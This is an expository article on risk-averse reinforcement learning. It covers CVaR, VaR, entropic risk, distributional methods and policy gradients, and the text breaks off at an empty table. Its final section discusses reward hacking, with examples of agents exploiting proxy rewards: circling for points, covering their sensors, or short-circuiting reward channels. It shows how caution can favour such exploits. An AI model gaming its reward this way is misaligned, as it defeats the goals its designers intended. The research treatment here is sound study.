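# Epistemic and aleatoric risk aversion in reinforcement learning

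## Two sources of uncertainty about a policy's return

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts in an environment, learns from numerical rewards which actions lead to good results. The usual goal is the highest possible average reward. But an agent with a high average reward can still cause rare disasters, and in driving or medicine, avoiding them may matter more than slightly better ordinary performance. Researchers have therefore designed risk-averse agents, which give up some average performance for better worst cases.

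Such an agent can do badly because of bad luck, such as a red light or a slipping wheel. It can also do badly because its model of the world is wrong or because the rewards it learned from don't match what its designers wanted. Researchers call uncertainty from chance *aleatoric*, after the Latin for dice, and uncertainty from ignorance *epistemic*, after the Greek for knowledge. An algorithm can guard against either or both, and the choice can change what the agent does.

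### Policies, returns and posteriors

The agent's problem is usually modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states and actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The return, Z, is the total reward from following a policy for one episode. Later rewards are often discounted, which means they are multiplied by a factor below one for each step of delay. Z is a random variable because transitions are random, and the policy may be too. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises its mean, E[Z].

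That description assumes the agent knows the transition and reward functions, but often it knows neither. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) illustrates this with a navigation system for automated taxis. The system starts each morning with epistemic uncertainty about which roads are busy, which it resolves by driving on them. It also faces aleatoric uncertainty, because traffic lights and pedestrian crossings delay the taxi at random however well the system knows the day's traffic. The direct route through the city centre is the fastest on average, but heavy traffic and a run of red lights occasionally combine to make the journey very long.

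A Bayesian agent represents its ignorance with a probability distribution over candidate models. It starts from a prior, and each observed transition raises the probability of the candidates that made that transition likely. The updated distribution is called the posterior. The same method applies to rewards. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm tries to infer the reward function behind a set of demonstrations. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) points out that infinitely many reward functions usually fit the same demonstrations. A Bayesian version therefore returns a posterior over reward functions, represented in practice by many samples. Each sample is a reward hypothesis, a candidate for what the designer or demonstrator wants.

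Under a fixed hypothesis θ about the model and reward, a policy's return varies by chance around its mean E[Z | θ]. Aleatoric risk aversion penalises this spread. The mean itself also varies from one hypothesis to the next, and epistemic risk aversion penalises that variation. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the epistemic version suits autonomous driving better because such systems are nearly deterministic and most of the uncertainty comes from missing information.

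### Where the line falls

In the taxi example, whether uncertainty about traffic is epistemic or aleatoric depends largely on the planner. A planner with separate hypotheses for "busy day" and "quiet day" has epistemic uncertainty about traffic, while one that uses a single distribution of journey times treats traffic as noise. In engineering, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, define the two kinds by the modeller's judgement: uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a finer model, and aleatory if the modeller sees none. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which most people would call random, though someone who knew the full physical state of the coin could predict the face better than chance. *The frame problem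 in quantitative practice* (2026) describes the distinction as "a modeling decision about where to stop refining". *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) gives radioactive decay as an exception, since no richer model would make it predictable, but hardly anything in a reinforcement learning problem is random in that way.

For an agent with a posterior, the working definition is that epistemic uncertainty is the posterior's spread over hypotheses, and aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that remains under each single hypothesis. Across machine learning, usage is less consistent. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) found that the two words are used for several different quantities, with "epistemic" defined variously in terms of densities, information and variances. They also showed that the expected information gain about a model's parameters,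 a popular score for epistemic uncertainty, can be a very inaccurate estimate of how much uncertainty further data would remove in the long run.

A posterior can also be wrong as a whole. Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that acting optimally on one's beliefs implies nothing about how well those beliefs match reality. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* uses a third term, ontological uncertainty, for doubt about whether the variables and the class of models are adequate. If every reward hypothesis leaves out something the designer cares about, an agent that is cautious across those hypotheses will still not account for it.

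### Value at risk, CVaR and entropic risk

A risk measure turns a distribution of returns into one number, and here a higher number is always better. The running example is a policy whose return is 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, which gives a mean of 7.

Value at risk, or VaR, is a quantile. At tail fraction α it is the smallest return z for which the probability of getting z or less reaches α:

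VaR_α(Z) = min{z : P(Z ≤ z) ≥ α}

In the running example, VaR is −20 at α = 0.10 and jumps to 10 at α = 0.11. At α = 0.11 it would still be 10 if the bad outcome were −2,000, because a quantile doesn't depend on how bad the outcomes beyond it are. Brown and colleagues also object that optimising a policy for VaR is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average of the worst α share of cases:

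CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u(Z) du

A smaller α gives a more cautious measure, and α = 1 gives the ordinary mean. (Notation varies, and Brown and colleagues write 0.95 for the worst 5%, which is α = 0.05 here.) For a continuous distribution, CVaR is the expected return given that the return is at or below VaR. This formula can fail when a single return has positive probability. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) gives the exact rule, which counts only as much of the probability at VaR as is needed to bring the tail's total to α. In the running case at α = 0.2, the worst fifth consists of the 10% of cases that pay −20 and another 10% that pay 10, so CVaR is −5. At α = 0.10 it is −20 and at α = 0.11 about −17.3, with no jump between them. Acerbi and Tasche also prove that the average of the lowest αn of n sampled returns converges to CVaR as n grows.

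The definition is awkward to optimise directly, because the tail itself moves whenever the policy changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, solved this for financial portfolios. They worked with losses to minimise. With the signs flipped for returns, their formula is

CVaR_α(Z) = max over σ of { σ − (1/α) E[(σ − Z)₊] }

where (x)₊ is x if x is positive and zero otherwise. The number σ is a trial threshold. Raising it by a small amount gains that amount, but it also increases the expected shortfall below the threshold, at a rate of P(Z < σ)/α. The gain outweighs the cost until the probability below σ reaches α, which puts the best σ at the value at risk. An algorithm can therefore adjust the policy and σ together and never has to locate the tail first. When a list of samples stands in for the distribution and returns are linear in the decision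 variables, the whole problem becomes a linear programme, a type that standard software solves quickly.

A third form of CVaR looks quite different. Imagine an adversary who may change the probabilities of the outcomes before the average is taken, under the restriction that no outcome's probability rises by a factor of more than 1/α and that the total stays at one. CVaR is the lowest mean the adversary can reach:

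CVaR_α(Z) = min over ξ of E[ξZ], with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1

At α = 0.2 the cap is 5, so the adversary can raise the probability of −20 from 0.1 to 0.5, and the mean drops to −5, as before. At α = 0.1 the cap is 10, which is enough to make −20 certain. This form explains why, as Rigter and colleagues remark, CVaR in a single MDP can be read as either aversion to chance or robustness to errors in the transition probabilities. The robustness doesn't extend to outcomes that have zero probability under the model, because the adversary can only multiply the model's probabilities.

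Researchers prefer CVaR to VaR partly because CVaR is *coherent*: a better return in every case never gets a lower value, adding a fixed amount to every return adds that amount to the value, scaling all returns by a positive factor scales the value equally, and a sum of returns is worth at least the sum of their separate values. VaR violates the last condition. For example, two independent bets that each pay 10 with probability 0.94 and lose 20 otherwise each have a VaR of 10 at α = 0.1. But there is an 11.6% chance that at least one bet loses, so the pair has a VaR of −10, which is less than the separate values' sum of 20.

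Entropic risk is the other measure that recurs in this literature:

−(1/b) log E[exp(−bZ)]

The exponential gives bad returns disproportionate weight, and a larger b makes the measure more cautious. For small b, the value is close to E[Z] − (b/2)Var[Z], the mean minus a penalty on variance. As b goes to infinity, the value approaches the worst possible return. In the running case, where the variance is 81, the entropic value at b = 0.01 is 6.56, and the approximation gives 6.60. The entropic value falls to −0.68 at b = 0.1 and −17.7 at b = 1. Entropic risk is not coherent, because it fails the scaling condition. With b = 0.1, doubling every reward changes the value from −0.68 to −17.2, so b is hard to interpret without knowing the units of reward.

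### One example, three different choices

Suppose an agent has two hypotheses about the reward its designer intended, A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and must choose among three policies. *Steady* always returns 5. *Gamble*, the running example, returns 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, whichever hypothesis is true. *Contested* always leads to the same outcome, which is worth 10 if A is the true reward and −20 if B is.

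Gamble and Contested both average 7. Mix luck and hypotheses into a single distribution and the two become identical, a 90% probability of 10 and a 10% probability of −20. The values at α = 0.1 are:

| Policy | Mean | CVaR over chance, under the mean reward | CVaR across hypotheses | Joint CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gamble | 7 | −20 | 7 | −20 | −20 |
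| Contested | 7 | 7 | −20 | −20 | −20 |

An agent with aleatoric risk aversion typically works with a single reward function. Here that is the posterior mean, under which Contested is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7 for certain. This return has no spread for CVaR to penalise, so the agent rejects Gamble and picks Contested, the only policy that does badly exactly when the designer meant B. An agent with epistemic risk aversion first averages over chance outcomes under each hypothesis. Gamble then has an expected return of 7 under both hypotheses, while Contested has 10 under A and −20 under B. The worst tenth of the posterior is B, so the agent picks Gamble.

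Joint CVaR applies CVaR once, to the mixed distribution, while nested CVaR applies it first over chance within each hypothesis and then across hypotheses. The two can disagree in other problems, but here both pick Steady. All of these choices hold for every α below 0.6, because with these two-point distributions the penalised policies are then worth less than Steady's 5. Entropic risk with b = 0.1 leads to the same choices.

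The usual joint risk measures cannot distinguish Gamble from Contested, whatever their level of caution. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) lists VaR, CVaR and entropic risk as law-invariant, meaning that their value depends only on the variable's distribution, and the two policies have the same mixed distribution. But the policies differ in practice. Over a hundred independent episodes, Gamble's total will probably fall within a couple of hundred of 700, whereas Contested's will be either 1,000 or −2,000, because any mistake about the reward recurs in every episode. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warned of this effect in structural engineering, where a shared unknown makes seemingly independent failures occur together. A clear answer from the designer about which reward is right would settle whether Contested is safe, but it would not reduce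 Gamble's risk.

A driving experiment in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) shows the gap when the dynamics are unknown instead of the reward. An agent must reach a target cell on a grid, and the short route crosses a hazard that appears only k times in its data, while every safe cell is well sampled. One agent minimises risk, measured by CVaR, under the maximum-likelihood estimate, the single model that best fits the data. Another applies the same CVaR rule to a credal set, a set of probability distributions that represents what the data leave uncertain. The single-estimate agent is unsafe exactly when k is small. Until the data contain a crash, its estimated crash probability is zero, and no reweighting of the tail can raise it. The credal-set agent avoids the shortcut from the start, and it still does so once the crash probability is known, because the risk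 from chance alone is then too high. Both agents have the same risk objective, so they behave differently because they represent ignorance differently.

### Early work

Both problems are older than modern reinforcement learning. In *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*, a doctoral study supervised by Ronald Howard at MIT, Silver (1963) placed prior distributions on unknown transition probabilities and, separately, on unknown rewards, and updated them with Bayes' rule. Silver based decisions on expected values, without risk aversion. In *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, Howard and Matheson (1972) studied randomness under a known model. They maximised the certain equivalent of the random reward, now called the entropic risk measure, which is the sure amount that a decision maker with constant risk sensitivity would accept in its place. In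 *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, Satia and Lave (1973) studied unknown transition probabilities, using a Bayesian formulation and a game-theoretic one whose max-min version seeks the best policy against the worst transition probabilities. The two lines of research stayed mostly separate, and in 2021 Rigter and colleagues still wrote that earlier work had generally dealt with one uncertainty or the other.

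## CVaR on chance outcomes in distributional reinforcement learning

Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms learn only the expected return for each state and action, which is not enough to maximise CVaR. Distributional reinforcement learning instead estimates the whole distribution of returns.

### Learning the distribution

The usual algorithms rely on Bellman's equation, under which the value of an action equals its expected reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state and action. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, removed the expectations:

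Z(x, a) =ᴰ R(x, a) + γ Z(X′, A′)

Here R is the random reward for taking action a in state x, γ is the discount factor, X′ and A′ are the random next state and action, and =ᴰ means the two sides have the same distribution. To update its estimate, the algorithm takes the distribution stored for the next state and action, shrinks it towards zero by the factor γ, shifts it by the reward, and mixes the results over the possible next states.

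For a fixed policy, repeating this update converges to the true distribution of returns from any initial guess. Bellemare and colleagues prove this with the Wasserstein metric, which measures roughly how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. When the agent improves its policy as it learns, the means still converge, but the distributions may not, because two policies with the same mean return can have very different spreads.

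A computer can store only a finite description of each distribution, so the categorical representation of Bellemare and colleagues fixes a grid of possible returns and learns a probability for each. When an updated return falls between grid points, as it usually does, the algorithm splits its probability between the two nearest. On a grid with steps of 5, for example, 80% of the probability of a return of 11 goes to 10 and 20% goes to 15. *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) credits the resulting algorithm, C51, with dramatic improvements on many Atari video games. But C51 still chose the action with the highest mean return, so learning a distribution doesn't by itself make an agent cautious.

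The quantile representation, which Dabney and colleagues introduced in 2018, fixes the probabilities and learns the returns. A neural network outputs N numbers for each action, and the i-th number estimates the quantile at level (i − 0.5)/N. For the quantile at level 0.1, the training penalty is 0.9 times the error when the estimate is above a sampled return and 0.1 times the error when it is below. The average penalty is lowest when a tenth of the samples fall below the estimate.

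CVaR is then easy to compute as the average of the lowest αN quantiles. For example, suppose N = 10 and an agent can choose between two actions, the policies Gamble and Steady from the previous section. Gamble's learned quantiles are −20 followed by nine 10s, and Steady's are ten 5s. An agent that averages all ten quantiles picks Gamble, by 7 to 5. At α = 0.2, it averages only the lowest two, which gives −5 for Gamble and 5 for Steady, so it picks Steady. Ten quantiles can't resolve a tail smaller than a tenth of the distribution, so practical systems use more.

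### The width of the distribution is not ignorance

Bellemare and colleagues write that the learned distribution Z describes the randomness of the agent's interaction with its environment, "rather than some measure of uncertainty about the environment itself". A wide distribution is therefore not a sign that the agent is unsure. The two are easy to confuse because some earlier work, which they cite, did use distributions over values to represent uncertainty about a model's parameters.

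Gamble's list stays wide however many episodes the agent sees, because its outcomes vary by chance. Contested's list, under the posterior mean reward, is ten 7s, so it has no width despite the doubt about what the designer meant. A narrow distribution also doesn't show that the agent has much experience. In a state the agent has rarely visited, the network still outputs N numbers, and they may happen to be close together.

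### CVaR of the total return can require memory

When the agent makes several choices in a row, there are two ways to apply CVaR. *Static* CVaR applies it once, to the total return of the episode. *Per-step* CVaR, also called dynamic CVaR, applies it at every step, to the immediate reward plus the CVaR value of what follows. *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) notes that the per-step version has its own Bellman equations, while the static version is easier to interpret.

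The static version is harder to plan for because the best action can depend on rewards already received. Suppose an episode starts with a reward of −20 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. The agent then reaches the same state in either case and chooses between a sure 4 and a coin flip between 0 and 10. At α = 0.1, without discounting, the four possible rules compare as follows:

| After the bad start | After the normal start | CVaR of the total at α = 0.1 |
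|---|---|---|
| Sure 4 | Sure 4 | −6 |
| Coin flip | Coin flip | −7.5 |
| Sure 4 | Coin flip | −8 |
| Coin flip | Sure 4 | −5.5 |

The best rule flips the coin only after the bad start. An episode with that start is in the worst tenth whatever happens next, so only its average matters, and the coin flip has the higher average. After a normal start, a losing flip would put the episode in the worst tenth. A rule based only on the current state can't do better than −6.

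Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, describe the more familiar case, in which an agent that has already collected a lot of reward can take more risk. Once its total reward is safely above the tail, a loss no longer affects CVaR.

The standard remedy, which Bäuerle and Ott proposed in 2011, builds on the formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev. For a fixed threshold σ, maximising CVaR means minimising the expected shortfall of the return below σ. The agent carries the threshold along as part of the state and updates it after each reward r:

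s′ = (s − r)/γ

In the example, the right initial threshold is 4. After the bad start, the threshold becomes 24, and the expected shortfall is 19 for the coin flip and 20 for the sure 4, so the agent flips. After a normal start, the threshold stays at 4, and the expected shortfall is 2 for the coin flip and 0 for the sure 4, so the agent takes the sure 4. To find σ, the planner alternates between solving for the best policy at the current σ and resetting σ to that policy's value at risk.

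Bastani, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an optimal policy needs to track only the current state and the reward so far, both for CVaR and for any other objective that is a weighted average of quantiles. They also prove that a planner can round the running total to a grid, with a loss that shrinks as the grid gets finer. Planning this way takes more computation, because each state must be considered once for every grid point. Learning from experience also gets harder because, as Lim and Malik point out, an agent may need to see the same transition many times under different thresholds.

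### What greedy CVaR fails to optimise

In each state, many distributional agents compute the CVaR of every action's learned distribution and take the action with the highest CVaR, keeping α fixed throughout and not using the running threshold. Dabney and colleagues proposed this rule in a second 2018 paper, on implicit quantile networks, and others adopted it. Lim and Malik prove that in general the rule optimizes neither static nor per-step CVaR, even when the best policy needs no memory.

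Their counterexamples are small enough to work through with numbers. Let α = 0.2. With probability 0.7, an episode gives a reward of 1 and ends. Otherwise it gives no reward and moves to a second state, where the agent chooses between a certain reward of 0.05 and a bet that yields 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3. In the second state the bet's CVaR is 0, because more than a fifth of its outcomes are 0, so the greedy agent takes 0.05. Its total return is 0.05 in 30% of episodes and 1 in the rest, which gives a static CVaR of 0.05. If it took the bet, its total return would be 0 in only 9% of episodes and 1 in the rest, which gives a static CVaR of 0.55.

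The greedy agent's mistake is using the same tail fraction in both states. Reaching the second state is itself unlucky and happens in 30% of episodes. The worst fifth of all episodes corresponds to two thirds of those, so the correct tail fraction in that state is 0.67. At that fraction, the bet is worth 0.55.

The greedy rule can also fail to optimize per-step CVaR. In a second example, the agent chooses at the start between a small sure reward and a gamble that pays nothing only if two events, each with probability 0.3, both happen. The gamble's static CVaR is again 0.55, but its per-step CVaR is 0 because per-step CVaR treats the worst fifth of outcomes as certain at each step. The greedy rule takes the gamble, which is optimal for static CVaR but not for per-step CVaR. Lim and Malik also give a case in which per-step CVaR is too optimistic, so it isn't just a more cautious substitute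 for static CVaR. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?*, separately prove that existing distributional methods can't guarantee a policy that is optimal, or even improved, under the chosen risk measure.

Lim and Malik's own method keeps one learned distribution per state and action but brings back the running threshold. The agent sets the threshold to the α-quantile of its best initial action and updates it after each reward. It then picks the action whose learned quantiles have the smallest average shortfall below the threshold. In the first counterexample, the threshold is still 1 in the second state. The average shortfall is 0.3 for the bet and 0.95 for the sure reward, so the agent bets. Training uses the same rule to choose the next action in the distributional update. The theory covers the case where there is a unique optimal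 policy that needs no memory. It is not known whether learning converges to that policy from an arbitrary start.

They compared the two rules on three problems:

- **A synthetic task.** The agent makes three choices in a row between a reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 and one with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. The best fixed policy switches to the safer reward when α falls below about 0.62. In the last state the greedy rule already switches at about 0.83, because it ignores how the earlier rewards average out. The threshold rule had a higher CVaR at every level tested.
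- **Option trading.** The agent decides when to exercise stock options. It trained on simulated prices fitted to ten large US stocks from 2005 to 2015 and faced real prices from 2016 to 2019. The threshold rule did better across tail fractions, with the largest gap at small α.
- **The Atari game *Asterix*.** After 30 million steps at α = 0.25, the greedy agent had a lower mean than the risk-neutral agent and also a lower CVaR, the quantity it was supposed to protect.

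The *Asterix* result comes from three training runs, and Lim and Malik say longer training might change it. The counterexamples are stronger evidence because the failures they show would persist however long the agent trained.

### A recursion over tail fractions, and its correction

The figure of 0.67 above suggests another way to plan: carry the tail fraction itself from state to state. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, built an algorithm on this idea. They worked with costs, and in terms of returns their recursion is

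V(x, y) = max over a of { r(x, a) + γ · min over ξ of Σ P(x′ | x, a) ξ(x′) V(x′, y ξ(x′)) }

where y is the current tail fraction and the sum runs over next states x′. The inner minimum is the adversary from the previous section's third form of CVaR, which here reweights the next states by factors ξ(x′) of at most 1/y. If it makes a state more likely, the tail fraction there rises by the same factor. In the first counterexample above, the adversary can raise the second state's probability from 0.3 to 1, which takes the tail fraction from 0.2 to 0.67.

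Chow and colleagues also proved that the static CVaR of an episode's return equals the worst expected return when an adversary may distort the transition probabilities at every step, provided the product of its multipliers along any path is at most 1/α. This limit is a single budget for the whole episode, so the adversary can't force the worst outcome at every step. Under per-step CVaR, it gets a new budget at each step.

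They tested the algorithm on a grid of 3,312 states with 80 obstacles, where a simulated vehicle moved in a random direction 5% of the time. After training on a correct map, the vehicle drove on maps where each obstacle had a 50% chance of having shifted by one cell. Out of 400 runs, the risk-neutral policy failed more than 120 times and the policy with α = 0.11 failed 5 times. On successful runs, the average cost was 18.1 for the risk-neutral policy and 18.9 for the policy with α = 0.11.

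In a sense, the result shows protection against ignorance, because the map was wrong, but the map errors resembled the chance errors in training. A vehicle that leaves a margin in case it slips one cell sideways also has a margin when an obstacle is one cell closer than the map shows. The experiment doesn't test other kinds of error, such as an obstacle missing from the map.

Chow and colleagues stated that the recursion gives the optimal policy, up to an error that vanishes as the grid of tail fractions becomes finer. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved this false in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*. In their counterexample, α is 0.5 and an episode begins in one of two states with equal probability. In the first state, the agent chooses between a certain reward of 0 and a bet that gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with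 probability 0.6. The second state gives a reward of 10.

There are only two deterministic policies, and randomising between them doesn't improve on the better one. The worst half of episodes averages 0 with the sure 0 and −14 with the bet. The best attainable CVaR is therefore 0, but the recursion gives 4.

The error comes from the order of the moves. A real agent commits to a policy before the adversary chooses the worst weights. In the recursion, the agent chooses its action after seeing the weights, an advantage that no actual policy has. If the adversary puts all its weight on the first state, the tail fraction there becomes 1, so only the mean matters and the agent bets, for an average of 40. If the adversary puts a weight of 0.4 there, the agent takes the sure 0. The adversary's best weight against such an agent is 0.6, where the two actions tie and the value is 4. An agent that follows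 the recursion could then choose the bet and end up with −14.

A finer grid of tail fractions doesn't help, because the error is in the equation. The error is dangerous because the recursion can only overstate the CVaR that an agent can reach. The recursion is still valid for evaluating a fixed policy, and methods that track accumulated reward are unaffected. The simulated crash counts of Chow and colleagues are also still valid, but the claim that the policy behind them was the best possible is no longer supported. Hau and colleagues list several later algorithms with the same flaw, including the Bayes-adaptive planner of Rigter and colleagues from 2021.

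### Policy gradients and the episodes they waste

Policy gradient methods avoid recursions over the return. They run a policy for a batch of episodes and adjust its parameters so that actions from good episodes become more likely. For CVaR, the usual estimate of the gradient from N episodes is

(1/(αN)) Σ over episodes with Rᵢ ≤ q of (Rᵢ − q) Σ over t of ∇ log π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ)

where Rᵢ is the return of episode i, q is the α-quantile of the batch, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. The factor Rᵢ − q is never positive, so the update makes the actions in the worst episodes less likely, most of all in those furthest below the quantile.

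Luo and Delage (2026) explain in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* why this method learns slowly. In a batch of 20 episodes at α = 0.1, only about two contribute to the update. If the agent finds an excellent route in one of the other 18, it learns nothing from it, a problem Greenberg et al. (2022) named "blindness to success". The gradient can also vanish. Early in training, the worst episodes often all run out of time with the same return. The quantile q then equals that return, so every Rᵢ − q in the update is zero and the policy doesn't change.

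One attempted fix, by Greenberg and colleagues, was to sample dangerous conditions more often, which requires control over the environment's randomness. In 2025, Mead and colleagues capped each return at the optimal policy's value at risk and maximised the mean of the capped returns. Their method uses every episode but requires knowing or guessing the cap.

Luo and Delage's method, published in January 2026, starts from the definition of CVaR as the average of VaR over the tail. They maximise a mixture of the two forms:

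(1 − ω) CVaR_α(Z) + ω E[VaR_β(Z)], with β drawn uniformly between 0 and α

Both terms have the same value, so the mixture leaves the goal unchanged. But it allows a second way to estimate the gradient, because VaR has a valid recursion of the kind that fails for CVaR. Hau and colleagues proved this in 2023. For VaR, the split of the tail fraction across next states is a maximisation, which can be swapped with the agent's own maximisation without changing the result.

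The algorithm learns a quantile function v(s, β), the β-quantile of the return from state s onwards, using every transition in every episode. During an episode, it also tracks the agent's current quantile level. After each reward, it calculates how much more return is needed to reach the original quantile, then finds the level at which the next state's quantile matches that amount. In the simplest version, an action at level β scores β if the outcome is at or above the predicted quantile and β − 1 if it is below. At level 0.1, a success scores +0.1 and a failure −0.9, so successes still contribute to learning, but less than failures.

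Luo and Delage tested the new method on three tasks, with 20 episodes per update and ten training runs per method. In one task, a maze with α = 0.1, the short route crosses a cell whose reward has the same mean as any other cell's but a standard deviation of 30. The plain CVaR gradient never learned a reasonable policy, because of the flat tail. Return capping reached high returns but didn't settle on the safe detour in every run, even though it was given the correct cap. The new method quickly settled on the detour.

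The second task was to land a simulated spacecraft, with noise of standard deviation 100 added to the reward for landing on the right half of the ground. At α = 0.2, only the new method came close to landing on the left every time, and it had the highest CVaR. The third task was to balance a pole on a cart, with noisy rewards on one side of the track. The plain CVaR gradient learned to avoid the noise, but slowly. Return capping learned faster but didn't avoid the noise consistently. The new method also learned faster than the plain gradient, and it avoided the noise consistently.

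The results support the claim about efficiency more than any claim about optimality. Luo and Delage leave open whether the quantile updates converge from an arbitrary start, and in two of the three tasks they reduced ω to zero during training, so the final stage used the plain CVaR gradient. Their policies also don't take past rewards into account. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) points out that most CVaR methods search only among such policies, which isn't sufficient to optimize static CVaR. In the coin-flip example above, such policies could reach −6 but not −5.5.

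## Why aversion to bad luck does not protect against a wrong reward

The methods in the previous section make an agent careful about how chance affects its total reward. They all take the reward function as given, but it is usually a proxy, meaning a rough stand-in for what the designer wants. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. When the agent may choose any stochastic policy, two reward functions meet this standard only if they rank all policies alike or one of them is constant. So for almost every proxy, an agent can change its policy in a way that raises the expected proxy return but lowers the expected true return.

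*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt et al., 2017) gives the example of an agent trained on a boat-racing game. The agent found that it could score highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly. It lost every race because of this strategy, not because of chance.

### Same proxy, same policy

In the model of Everitt and colleagues, each state has a true reward, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the agent observes. For example, a house robot may find that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In that state, the corruption function maps every true reward to the maximum.

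Two situations can have the same transition probabilities and the same proxy reward but different true rewards. Each policy then has the same distribution of proxy returns in both. A risk measure depends only on that distribution, so it gives each policy the same value in both situations, and the agent chooses the same policy. That policy may be right in one situation and disastrous in the other. Making α smaller or replacing CVaR with entropic risk doesn't fix this.

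Everitt and colleagues derive a lower bound on the damage from a similar pairing. For any situation with true rewards between 0 and 1, they construct a mirror image in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r, with a corruption function that keeps the observed rewards the same. Over t steps, a policy with an expected true return of G in the original gets t − G in the mirror image. Let M and m be the highest and lowest expected true returns that any policy can reach in the original. The policy falls short of the best by M − G in the original and by G − m in the mirror image. These shortfalls add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more.

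If any true reward and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible agent. This bound also applies to agents with epistemic risk aversion. They can do better only by assuming some connection between the data and the true reward. A posterior over reward hypotheses provides that connection.

Aversion to chance has no effect when returns are deterministic. The CVaR of a constant is that constant, so an agent that maximises CVaR ranks deterministic policies exactly as an ordinary agent does. The boat race in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small test environments, is an example. The boat earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, and it can earn as much by stepping back and forth on one arrow tile as by sailing round the track. Neither policy involves luck, so both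 have the same CVaR at every α.

### When caution causes the failure

Aversion to chance can also make the outcome worse. Suppose an agent must choose between two policies. The intended policy returns 150 or 60 with equal probability, under both the proxy and the true reward. The exploit always returns 100 under the proxy reward, but its true return is −50.

An ordinary agent picks the intended policy because its mean proxy return is 105, compared with 100 for the exploit. An agent that maximises CVaR at α = 0.1 picks the exploit, because the intended policy's CVaR is 60 and the exploit's is 100. This choice lowers the expected true return from 105 to −50. Less cautious agents can make the same choice, since CVaR favours the exploit at every α below 0.9 and entropic risk favours it once b exceeds about 0.005. At α = 0.1, the cautious agent would choose any exploit with a guaranteed proxy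 return between 60 and 105, while the ordinary agent would still choose the intended policy.

An exploit can plausibly give steady rewards because it can disconnect the reward from the noisy world it is supposed to measure. In a task from Leike and colleagues, an agent waters tomatoes that each have a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The agent can also put a bucket over its head, which makes all the tomatoes look watered. The reward from real watering depends partly on chance, while the bucket gives the maximum observed reward for as long as the agent keeps it on. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes Ring and Orseau's earlier thought experiment, the delusion box, which lets an agent alter its own observations. The box gives a constant reward of 1, while the average reward without it is below 1.

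In these examples, the exploit also has the higher mean reward, so an ordinary agent would choose it too. Caution changes the decision only when the exploit has the lower mean. For example, if reaching the bucket took so long that watering the tomatoes had a slightly higher mean, an ordinary agent would water them, but a sufficiently cautious one might still go for the bucket.

CVaR can also magnify errors in the reward. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) study agents that learn a reward from human comparisons, some of which an adversary has reversed. They point out that CVaR can multiply the weight of the worst trajectories by up to 1/α, so errors there count for more than they would in the mean. For example, suppose a policy returns 100 in 90% of episodes and 0 in the rest, and the proxy wrongly scores the bad outcome as 80.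 The mean rises from 90 to 98, but CVaR at α = 0.1 rises from 0 to 80. CVaR is less sensitive than the mean to errors on good outcomes. If the proxy instead scores the good outcome as 120, the mean rises from 90 to 108 and CVaR stays at 0.

Ni and Lai also prove an upper bound on how much CVaR their algorithm loses while it learns. The part due to reversed comparisons grows in proportion to 1/α, and the leading part due to ordinary sampling error in proportion to 1/√α. At α = 0.1, these factors are 10 and about 3.2. The algorithm guards only against bad luck. In each episode, it plans with the most favourable reward function consistent with the data. This helps it explore, and it relies on later comparisons to correct its mistakes.

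### Adding the doubt to the model

Suppose the agent now gives a probability of 0.2 to a second reward hypothesis, under which the exploit returns −50. The intended policy has the same returns under both hypotheses. At α = 0.1, the possible objectives compare as follows:

| Objective | Intended policy | Exploit | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
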